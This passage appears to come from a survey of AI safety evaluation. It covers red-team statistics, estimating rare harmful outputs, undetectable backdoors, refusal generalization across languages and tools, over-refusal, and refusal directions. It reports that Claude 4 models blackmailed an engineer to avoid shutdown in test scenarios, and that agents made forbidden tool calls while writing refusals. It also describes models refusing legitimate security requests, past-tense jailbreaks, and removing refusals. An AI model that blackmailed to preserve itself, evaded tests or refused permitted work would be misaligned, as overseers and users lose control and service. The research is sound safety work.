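A developer may also want to know how much a clean result should change an earlier opinion of the model. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is less than 1. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the elevated rate by

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

The closer Λ is to 1, the less informative the result is. The table uses r = 0.5, so it compares a model that fails at rate p with one that fails half as often. AdvBench has 520 prompts.

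| Elevated failure rate p | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 prompts | Factor by which passing 520 prompts reduces the odds | Prompts needed to reduce the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.30 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

A modest test is informative about common failures. A model with a failure rate of 1 percent has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 prompts. For rare failures, the required number of prompts grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure rate. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible test and asks when a clean result would at least halve the odds that the model has an elevated failure rate. Setting e^(−100,000 × p × 0.5) equal to 0.5 gives p = 1.4 in 100,000. If the elevated rate is lower than that, passing all 100,000 prompts reduces the odds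 by less than half.

Halving the odds is also a low standard. Suppose the two hypotheses start equally likely and releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The odds then have to fall to 1 in 100 before release makes sense. That takes 915 clean prompts for a failure rate of 1 percent and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01 percent.

A single failure can be more or less informative than a clean result, depending on the failure rates being compared. When the elevated rate p is 0.001 percent, one failure in 520 prompts almost doubles the odds that the rate is elevated, while a clean result barely changes them. When p is 1 percent, one failure is evidence for the acceptable rate, because we would expect about five failures at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate.

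Kaur applied these calculations to eight test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to put an upper limit of 1 percent on the failure rate, but none has the 2,995 or so needed for a limit of 0.1 percent. Comparing two models is harder. If one model fails 1 percent of the time and another half as often, each suite would have between a 15 and 59 percent chance of detecting the difference. An 80 percent chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. These figures depend only on the number of prompts and on assumed failure rates, so they don't measure the quality of the prompts. Two of the suites also measure something other than harmful answers, since one tests for excessive refusals and the other uses multiple-choice questions.

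### Why a skilled search can outweigh a long list

The same formula applies when testers develop their prompts as they go, except that the probability that a whole search succeeds replaces each failure rate. If this probability is q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against an acceptable one, an unsuccessful search multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If a red-team search would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one, an unsuccessful search reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same for a failure rate of 0.1 percent. A search that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones is much less useful, since even five unsuccessful searches reduce the odds by a factor of only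 7.6. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a search is a good test, because the search must also succeed less often against acceptable models.

Kaur chose these probabilities as illustrations, and real ones are difficult to measure. Testers have to run the search on a model they already know is unsafe to measure q₁, and on one they know is acceptable to measure q₀. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each in response to the last answer, has completed one search, not a hundred independent trials. If the target model behaves better when it detects a test, the q₁ measured on the known unsafe model will be too high, and the clean result will be weaker evidence that the target is acceptable than the formula suggests.

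### Harmful answers that one try misses

Testers often judge whether a model handles a request safely from a single answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared single answers with repeated sampling. They gave five openly available models 313 plainly stated harmful requests. For each request, they generated one answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 more at a temperature of 1. An automatic judge rated every answer.

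| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Errors by the judge could account for part of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would report a harmful answer to 63 percent of the requests even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made such errors much less often, at least on that model's answers. The number of samples per request also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but the order reversed after 1,000.

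Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and probabilities below one in 10,000 would take even more. Angell and colleagues therefore use *importance sampling*. They draw k answers from a second model q that gives harmful answers more often, and correct for the difference with a density ratio:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · π(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here π is the model under test, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose π gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and q gives it half the time. Each time the answer appears, it counts as 0.0002 instead of 1. In 500 samples from q it appears about 250 times, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000, with a typical error of under 5 percent. If the 500 samples came from π instead, the answer would probably not appear.

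To build q, the researchers compare the network's internal states on harmful and harmless examples and take the average difference. Adding a multiple of this difference to the internal states while the model generates text makes harmful answers more likely. Too large a multiple produces answers that π would hardly ever give, and the estimate becomes erratic. They reduce this by mixing the probabilities of q with those of π, or by switching to π after the first few tokens. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests and use them for the rest.

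The estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison leaves out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it does not directly test the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. It also assumes that q gives a reasonable probability to all the main kinds of harmful answer π can give. If q almost never produces one of them, a finite sample will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Nazeri and colleagues also guide generation toward harmful answers, because ordinary sampling from an aligned model usually leaves their lower bound at zero.

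Angell and colleagues then asked another model to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. The rewordings mostly kept the same meaning, but they often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of harm was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A typical rewording would matter less than the worst one. Still, thousands of safe answers to one wording don't put an upper bound on the probability of harm for another.

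### Forecasting the worst unseen prompt

When prompts differ this much, most of the risk may come from a few of the worst ones, which a small test will probably not include. Jones and colleagues try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They measure the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt, even if no harmful answer has actually appeared. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their forecast assumes that for large n

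−ln Q(n) ≈ A/n^d

where A and d are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. The formula comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume that a transformed version of the harm probability follows the family called Gumbel.

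Suppose that Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the formula predicts another fall of a third with each further tenfold increase in n. The forecast is therefore 0.2 percent for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000, and 6.5 percent for the worst of a million. This forecast can be made even if none of the first thousand prompts produced a harmful answer.

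The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 percent of cases, and too low in 34 percent. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test values, were too low in 72 percent of cases.

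In most of these experiments, the harmful event was the model producing one fixed sentence, whose probability the researchers could compute directly. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of producing such an answer would exceed one half. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about behavior such as seeking power, where the researchers varied the system prompts instead of the requests.

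All these forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the trend in the ten highest values continues. The experiments extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but a forecast from a thousand prompts to a billion would have to extend six. Prompts that cause failures through a different mechanism could break the trend at any point without affecting the ten values used for the fit.

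Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk on unseen prompts, using their estimates for the probability of any harmful answer. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The researchers divided 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30 percent to estimate F, and accurately predicted the risk on the other 70 percent. Each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly all the original requests must have appeared in both parts. The test therefore covered new wordings of the same requests, not new kinds of request.

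### Estimating rare behavior from outputs alone

Both of these approaches work best with access to a model's probabilities or weights, which companies often don't provide. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) need only the model's answers. They first define a distribution of prompts exactly. A fixed calculation turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a smaller, separate model. The same calculation can supply prompts for any model under test.

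To reach rare behavior, the researchers raise the threshold in stages. In their main example, excessively long output, they draw 1,000 prompts, keep the 10 percent with the longest answers, and make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, accepting only changes that keep the answer above the new threshold. This produces another 1,000 cases, of which they again keep the top 10 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5 percent of the final group reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of an answer that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The procedure used 3,700 answers, and the same number of ordinary samples would have contained only about one that long.

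Four comparisons with ordinary sampling gave consistent results. But when the researchers built the prompt distribution from a different small model, the estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of overlong output fell from 54.5 to 0.9 percent. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are controlled measurements for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment. They studied only overlong and repetitive output, not harmful content.

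The method also depends on intermediate steps between ordinary and extreme behavior. Output length provides them, because a prompt that produces 2,000 tokens may be close to one that produces 8,000. If a behavior appeared only in response to one exact phrase, results from nearby prompts would not help the search find it.

### Certifying a space of conversations

Harm can also emerge over several turns of a conversation. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of such harm with a method called C3LLM. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they collect 100 related but less harmful queries and link those with similar meanings. They define rules for drawing a sequence of five queries, ranging from picking them at random to following a chain of links. Five different queries drawn from 100 can form about 9 billion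 sequences.

For each goal and rule, the researchers draw 50 sequences, hold the conversations and have GPT-4o judge whether any answer reveals the harmful information. They use the standard Clopper–Pearson formula to turn the number of failures into a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate. The interval's width depends on the number of conversations drawn, not on the size of the space, so a sample of 50 is enough for a valid statement about all 9 billion sequences. But the statement is weak when the model is safe, because even with no failures in 50 conversations, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1 percent.

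For DeepSeek-R1, the typical interval on cybercrime goals was 72 to 94 percent under one rule for drawing conversations. In 157 of 160 combinations of goal and rule, the interval's lower end was more than 5 percentage points above the model's failure rate on separate single questions. The intervals also depended on the rule. Claude Sonnet 4's typical interval on cybercrime goals was 3 to 21 percent under one rule and 20 to 47 percent under another. Each interval is a valid estimate for its own distribution of conversations, but neither covers a conversation that includes a query outside the original 100. Any errors the judge makes also affect the intervals.

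*BEAVER* (2025) removes the uncertainty that comes from sampling answers. For each prompt, it computes bounds that are certain to contain the model's probability of violating a rule. A developer can then draw 300 prompts, count those that the bounds identify as risky, and compute an interval for their share in the distribution. The result still depends on the chosen distribution of prompts.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

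The methods above fail when they sample from the wrong distribution or when rare failures don't follow the pattern of common ones. A dishonest developer could deliberately cause both. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could include a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it slightly.

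Their first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but producing a valid signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The dishonest company adds this check to the model, which treats part of every input as a possible signature. The backdoor determines the output if the signature is valid, and otherwise the model behaves exactly as it did before.

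Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a model can be backdoored so that no efficient test finds an input on which it differs from the original, even if the testers choose inputs freely and can read the model's weights. Finding such an input would amount to forging a digital signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help testers create new ones.

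If a test of 10,000 ordinary applications finds no difference, the rule of three still gives a correct bound of 0.03 percent for ordinary applications, which almost never contain a valid signature. But someone with the key can trigger the backdoor every time, using inputs that belong to the untested share w.

With the first construction, someone who reads the weights might notice the code that checks signatures. A second construction hides this as well. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. If certain cryptographic problems are as hard as the proof assumes, no efficient inspection of the finished model can tell whether it has a backdoor. This proof covers simple classifiers with one hidden layer, so it does not establish that anyone could do the same to a large language model. If the assumptions hold, the results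 do rule out a general testing method that would find every possible backdoor.

An attacker who can only add misleading examples to the training data, which is called *poisoning*, is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor can't have this kind of protection if the secret rule for triggering it enters training only through the labels of examples. The model then has to learn the rule from the examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples from the same distribution could run the same training procedure and learn it too. If the rule is infeasible to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

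In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender in this theorem already has examples labeled as triggering the backdoor, whereas a red team that has found no failures has no such examples.

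## Do refusals learned from examples carry over to unfamiliar requests?

Refusals learned from examples often carry over to unfamiliar requests, but unevenly. Models trained to refuse using only English examples also refuse most harmful requests in other European languages. However, models with access to tools carry out some requests that they refuse in chat, and in one experiment a model did so about half the time. Models also refuse some legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones.

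### Several rules fit the same examples

Developers usually include harmless requests with helpful answers in refusal training, so that the model can't succeed by refusing everything. The loss, −ln π(y | x), depends only on the probability the model gives to each written answer y, not on which features of the request x it uses to produce that answer.

Suppose the data contain one request about burglary and one about bread. The table compares four rules: refuse anything about burglary (topic), refuse requests that contain "break into" (wording), refuse chat questions about burglary (format), and refuse whatever would probably help a burglar (expected harm).

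| Request | Topic | Wording | Format | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: How do I break into my neighbor's house? | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Training: How do I bake bread? | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| New: Which locks are hardest to break into? | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |
| New: How can I enter my neighbor's house unnoticed? | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
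| New: An instruction to open the neighbor's smart lock with a software tool | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Refuse |

All four rules fit the training examples, but any two of them disagree on at least one new request. The developer would need examples that separate the features, such as a harmless question about locks, because more examples like the first two would also fit all four rules.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven openly available models a tool that fetches a web page and asked them to use a particular page for a harmful purpose. To test which parts of a request affected whether the models fetched the page, they divided 147 of the requests into a topic, an operation (such as "explain how to produce") and a phrase asking for detail, and replaced or removed each part. Changing the operation altered how often the models fetched the page by 19 percentage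 points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the phrase asking for detail. When they asked for something protective or educational on the same topics, six of the seven models fetched the page almost every time.

These six models' refusals depend on more than the topic. But replacing the operation changes the words as well as the purpose, so the experiment can't show whether the models refuse because of the wording or the expected harm.

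In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt offered an influential early explanation of why refusals fail to carry over to unfamiliar requests. A model learns its abilities from a very wide range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range of requests. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it. This explanation predicts that refusals will fail where the model is competent and refusal examples are scarce, but experiments are needed to measure how far refusals extend beyond the examples.

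### From one language to another

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, measured how refusals transfer among 12 European languages. They took two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that other developers had altered to remove refusals, and trained both with DPO on pairs that favored a refusal over a harmful answer. Each language had 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests, both covering the same 14 categories of harm.

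The table gives the percentage of test requests that received a harmful answer. The high-resource languages, for which a lot of training text exists, are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Refusal training | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
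|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All languages except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the larger model, English-only training eliminated 87 percent of the harmful answers in low-resource languages. After this training, the rate of harmful answers was 0.05 percent in English but 19.8 percent in Slovenian. A test in English would therefore have been almost no help in predicting the Slovenian rate. Training on all 12 languages worked much better, but it also used 12 times as many pairs, so the added languages may not explain all of the improvement.

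The smaller model, by contrast, gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages after training on English alone than after training on all 12 languages. English-only training also reduced the share of answers in the right language, by nearly 40 percent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If the model was switching to English, that may have helped its English refusals carry over.

Refusals also carried over better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. The smaller model gave harmful answers to 6 percent of Latvian requests after training on English alone, but to 35 percent of English requests after training on the same number of Latvian pairs. Refusals carried over better between related languages. After training on Spanish, the rate of harmful answers was 1.9 percent in Portuguese and 23.8 percent in Latvian.

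### From chat to tools

An *agent* is a model that can act through software tools by writing function calls that a program executes. By 2024, evidence suggested that refusals learned in chat did not fully carry over to these actions. *AgentHarm* (2024) found that, when given a standard attack prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7 percent of harmful tasks in chat form but only 29.5 percent of similar tasks in agent form.

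Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared how models behave in chat and as agents with tools, using 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a version for each setting. The tools could, for example, place a trade, retrieve a patient's record or change a grade. They used fixed rules to classify tool calls as unsafe, for example when a call lacked a required authorization. The table shows how often each model refused in chat and how often it made an unsafe call for a request it had refused in chat.

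| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Same, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe tool call afterward. The agent versions of the prompts also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the prompts and policies the same in a test of financial transactions. Some models that fully followed the policy in text still took high-risk actions once they had tools.

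A low rate of unsafe calls can mean that a model rarely uses tools. Command R made a call for only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found the same problem in a larger test of six commercial and open models. With a neutral system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of tests, while the other models did so in 21 to 33 percent. But Claude made no calls at all in 74 percent of its tests. In tests with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time.

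A model can also refuse a request in writing but still make the forbidden tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 such cases in about 4,500 tests, even though the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorized. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 tests that ended in a written refusal. Some of these calls may have been exploratory, with the model refusing only after it saw the result. A later refusal would make little difference if the call had already sent money or exported a file.

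These comparisons test finished models, whose training data are mostly unknown. Nawal and colleagues did the refusal training themselves, using 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers for each of their seven models. None of the examples contained a tool call. On new harmful requests, the rate at which the model fetched the page fell by 20 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 55 for Hermes-3 and 62 for Mistral-Nemo. All three still fetched the page for at least 95 percent of harmless requests.

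The other four models provide no clear evidence of transfer. Two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one produced repeated tool-call tokens, and one fetched the page less often for both harmful and harmless requests. The researchers ran the training only once per model, so another run could turn out differently.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in Anthropic's training of Claude. Nearly all the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. When the models could act as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes behaved very badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which left the models to fall back on patterns from their original training text, including fiction about AI. Claude Sonnet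 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

One remedy was to vary the system prompts in the training chats and add descriptions of tools, while leaving the users' requests unchanged. This substantially reduced misbehavior in the agent scenarios, even though the tools were no help with the requests. The format of the training data therefore seems to have mattered. But training on chats without tools can also carry over, as Anthropic found with chats in which Claude gave users reasoned advice about ethical dilemmas.

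Defenses set up with one kind of tool can work fairly well on others. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defenses with only 55 file-system tasks and tested them on eight other kinds of tool, including databases and online shops. Attacks on the unprotected agents succeeded 41 to 63 percent of the time. One existing defense reduced this to between 16 and 34 percent, and the paper's own method reduced it further in nearly every case.

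Safe action may nonetheless be harder to generalize than action alone. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues this using the *Lipschitz constant* L, which is the most that the correct behavior can change per unit of change in the task. A learner that knows the correct behavior for one task knows it for another task at distance d only to within a margin of L · d. At a distance of 0.1, this margin is 0.1 if L is 1, and 1 if L is 10.

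Slutzky and colleagues prove that, for a standard problem in control theory, a requirement to withstand disturbances can make L arbitrarily larger under certain technical conditions. They also trained a small Llama model to imitate a teacher on customer-management tasks. The model learned the training tasks about equally well from a safe teacher and from one that ignored safety, but what it learned from the safe teacher carried over less well to new tasks. The proof covers only linear control systems, so the evidence for language models comes from the Llama experiment.

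### From one wording or topic to another

Rewording can get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, even when the language and format stay the same. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded harmful requests to GPT-4o in the past tense, trying up to 20 rewordings of each. The success rate rose from 1 percent to 88 percent, though some of the increase may come from the extra attempts.

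Topics are harder to study, because most categories of harm overlap. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training models to answer only certain kinds of task and reject everything else, harmful or not. In one setup, Mistral-7B was trained to accept language tasks, such as summaries and story endings, and reject mathematics and program execution. The other setup reversed this. They then tested the model on question answering and general requests, such as asking for a recipe, neither of which appeared in training in either setup. The table gives the percentage of requests it rejected, and higher is better.

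| Method | Language tasks allowed: trained kinds | Language tasks allowed: unseen kinds | Math and programs allowed: trained kinds | Math and programs allowed: unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 70 | 42 | 33 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 95 | 28 | 99 | 52 |
| DPO | 100 | 54 | 100 | 78 |
| Circuit Breakers | 100 | 79 | 100 | 96 |
| Separate classifier | 100 | 91 | 100 | 93 |

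Fine-tuning on written rejections, the method closest to ordinary refusal training, worked almost perfectly on the kinds of request in the training data. When language tasks were allowed, the fine-tuned models rejected fewer requests of unseen kinds than models given only the system prompt, although the results varied enough that this could be chance. All the trained models also had the system prompt, with its instruction to reject everything outside the allowed tasks, so they could have followed a broader rule than the examples required.

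Circuit Breakers trains the model so that its internal states on requests it should reject are as unrelated as possible to what they were before, which disrupts the answer. The separate classifier uses the original model's internal states to determine whether the model may answer. Both carried over to unfamiliar requests better than fine-tuning, but they also rejected more requests that they should have accepted. When language tasks were allowed, Circuit Breakers wrongly rejected 10 percent of them and the classifier 19 percent, compared with 1 percent for fine-tuning.

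As Yunis and colleagues added more kinds of task to the rejection set, fine-tuning worked much better on unseen kinds. The number of examples mattered less than their variety, and most methods worked well with as few as 128.

### Refusing legitimate requests

A model that relies on topic or wording will also refuse harmless requests, like the question about locks. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 real requests, all legitimate, from a US college competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Counting uselessly vague answers as refusals, three models released in 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6 percent.

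The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained security-sensitive words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the others, a ratio of 2.72. Campbell and colleagues describe the neutral requests as equivalent in meaning, but the overall refusal rate implies that only about 5 percent of requests contained such words, so they seem to have compared a small group with everything else. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, since the models refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system against attack but none about reading logs.

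The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they had permission, for example by saying they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6 percent of requests without such a statement. In a more direct test, the researchers removed the statement from the same requests, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. The models may refuse these requests more often because attackers often make the same claim. The models refused 50 percent of requests that had both a sensitive word and a statement of permission, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

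Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refuse requests whose meaning is close to that of harmful ones. A classifier that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, could tell a refused request from an answered one 83 percent of the time. A classifier that used only sensitive words and statements of permission succeeded 57 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent, so the models were probably not matching a simple list of words. If they are right, the same tendency that extends refusals to new harmful requests also extends them to a defender's questions.

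### A shared refusal signal

A language model represents each token it processes with a long list of numbers, called an internal state. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues traced refusals in chat models to one direction in the space of these states. This direction is the difference between the average state on harmful requests and the average state on harmless ones. Removing it from the states suppresses refusals, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. Developers removed the refusals from the Llama models in the language experiment by removing this direction.

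A shared direction in the model's activations could explain why refusals carry over only in part. If harmful requests in many languages and formats activate the same direction, training that connects it to refusal will affect them all. An unfamiliar request that activates it only weakly will still get an answer.

Research on refusals in different languages supports the idea of a shared signal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) translated harmful requests into 13 languages to test whether a direction found in one language controls refusals in another. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extended this work to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and the English direction worked in all three. Directions derived from Bashkir and Tajik, in which the model's safety behavior was poor, did not reliably work in any language.

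A weaker signal explains only part of why models make unsafe tool calls. Gupta and colleagues found that the signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of their five models, and that in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 90 percent of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13 to 34 percent of the other models'. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call at all. When a model still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80 percent of the time. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than whether that call is safe.

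They also reproduced the original result only in part. Removing the direction reduced refusals in three models but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. In four of the five models, including those two, the chosen direction failed the original method's check that removing it barely changes the model's behavior on harmless requests. A poor choice of direction could therefore explain some of the discrepancy. Nawal and colleagues also found that strengthening the refusal direction reduced harmful page requests by 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo but increased them by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B.

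### Refusals in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The training loss helps to explain why. Suppose that before training, a model starts its answer to a harmful request with "I can't" 2 percent of the time, and after that opening it completes the written refusal half the time. The loss is

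−ln 0.02 − ln 0.5 = 3.91 + 0.69 = 4.61

If training raises the probability of the refusal's opening to 90 percent and changes nothing else, the loss drops to 0.80. The model now refuses far more often, but in the 10 percent of cases where it starts another way, it is as likely as before to continue with harmful content. None of the examples contains a refusal after a helpful opening, so the loss does not directly constrain what the model writes after one.

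This could also contribute to the gap in refusals between chat and tool use. An agent can start its response with a tool call instead of words, and chat examples never show it declining to make one. It can also make the call and then write a refusal. Nawal and colleagues found that a third of the page requests their models made for harmful purposes were accompanied by a written refusal.

Yunis and colleagues found a related pattern when they compared internal states before and after training. Fine-tuning and DPO mainly changed the states near the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins, while Circuit Breakers changed them throughout. Circuit Breakers also worked better against prompts designed to get around the restriction.

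### Removing refusals

Developers sometimes train *helpful-only* models to comply with every request, for example to test for dangerous abilities without refusals getting in the way. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes how far this training carries over. The researchers examined helpful-only versions of Claude and Qwen, then trained their own on examples of complying with harmful requests.

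A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and when it did comply, it often expressed regret if the user asked about its answer. Most of the helpful-only models kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. Their training had weakened refusals without teaching them to follow instructions about when to refuse. Some also showed emergent misalignment. Further training on a written description of the intended character reduced most of these problems.

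Compliance, however, carried over well between languages. Qwen models trained only on English examples also complied with most harmful requests in Chinese. They refused fewer questions about politically sensitive topics in Chinese too, even when the training data didn't cover those topics.

A further experiment suggests that some refusals don't come from refusal training. The researchers took base models, which have learned only to predict text, and used harmless mathematics problems to teach them to follow instructions. The models then followed instructions on other subjects, but some often refused harmful requests.

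## How far does training on one kind of prompt change behavior on others?

Training a language model on one kind of prompt can change its answers to very different prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. In one well-known case, fine-tuning a model on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Across many training runs, how much a model's answers change on its training prompts helps predict how much they change on other prompts, but it doesn't limit that change for any single model.

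### One set of weights for every prompt

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose that one training step makes answer y to prompt x more likely. The step moves the weights by η ∇ln π(y | x), where η is the step size and the gradient ∇ln π lists how fast the log-probability changes with each weight. The log-probability of any answer y′ to any other prompt x′ then changes by approximately

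η ∇ln π(y′ | x′) · ∇ln π(y | x)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. y′ becomes more likely if the sum is positive and less likely if it is negative. To first order, its probability stays the same only if the products cancel exactly or no weight has a nonzero entry in both gradients.

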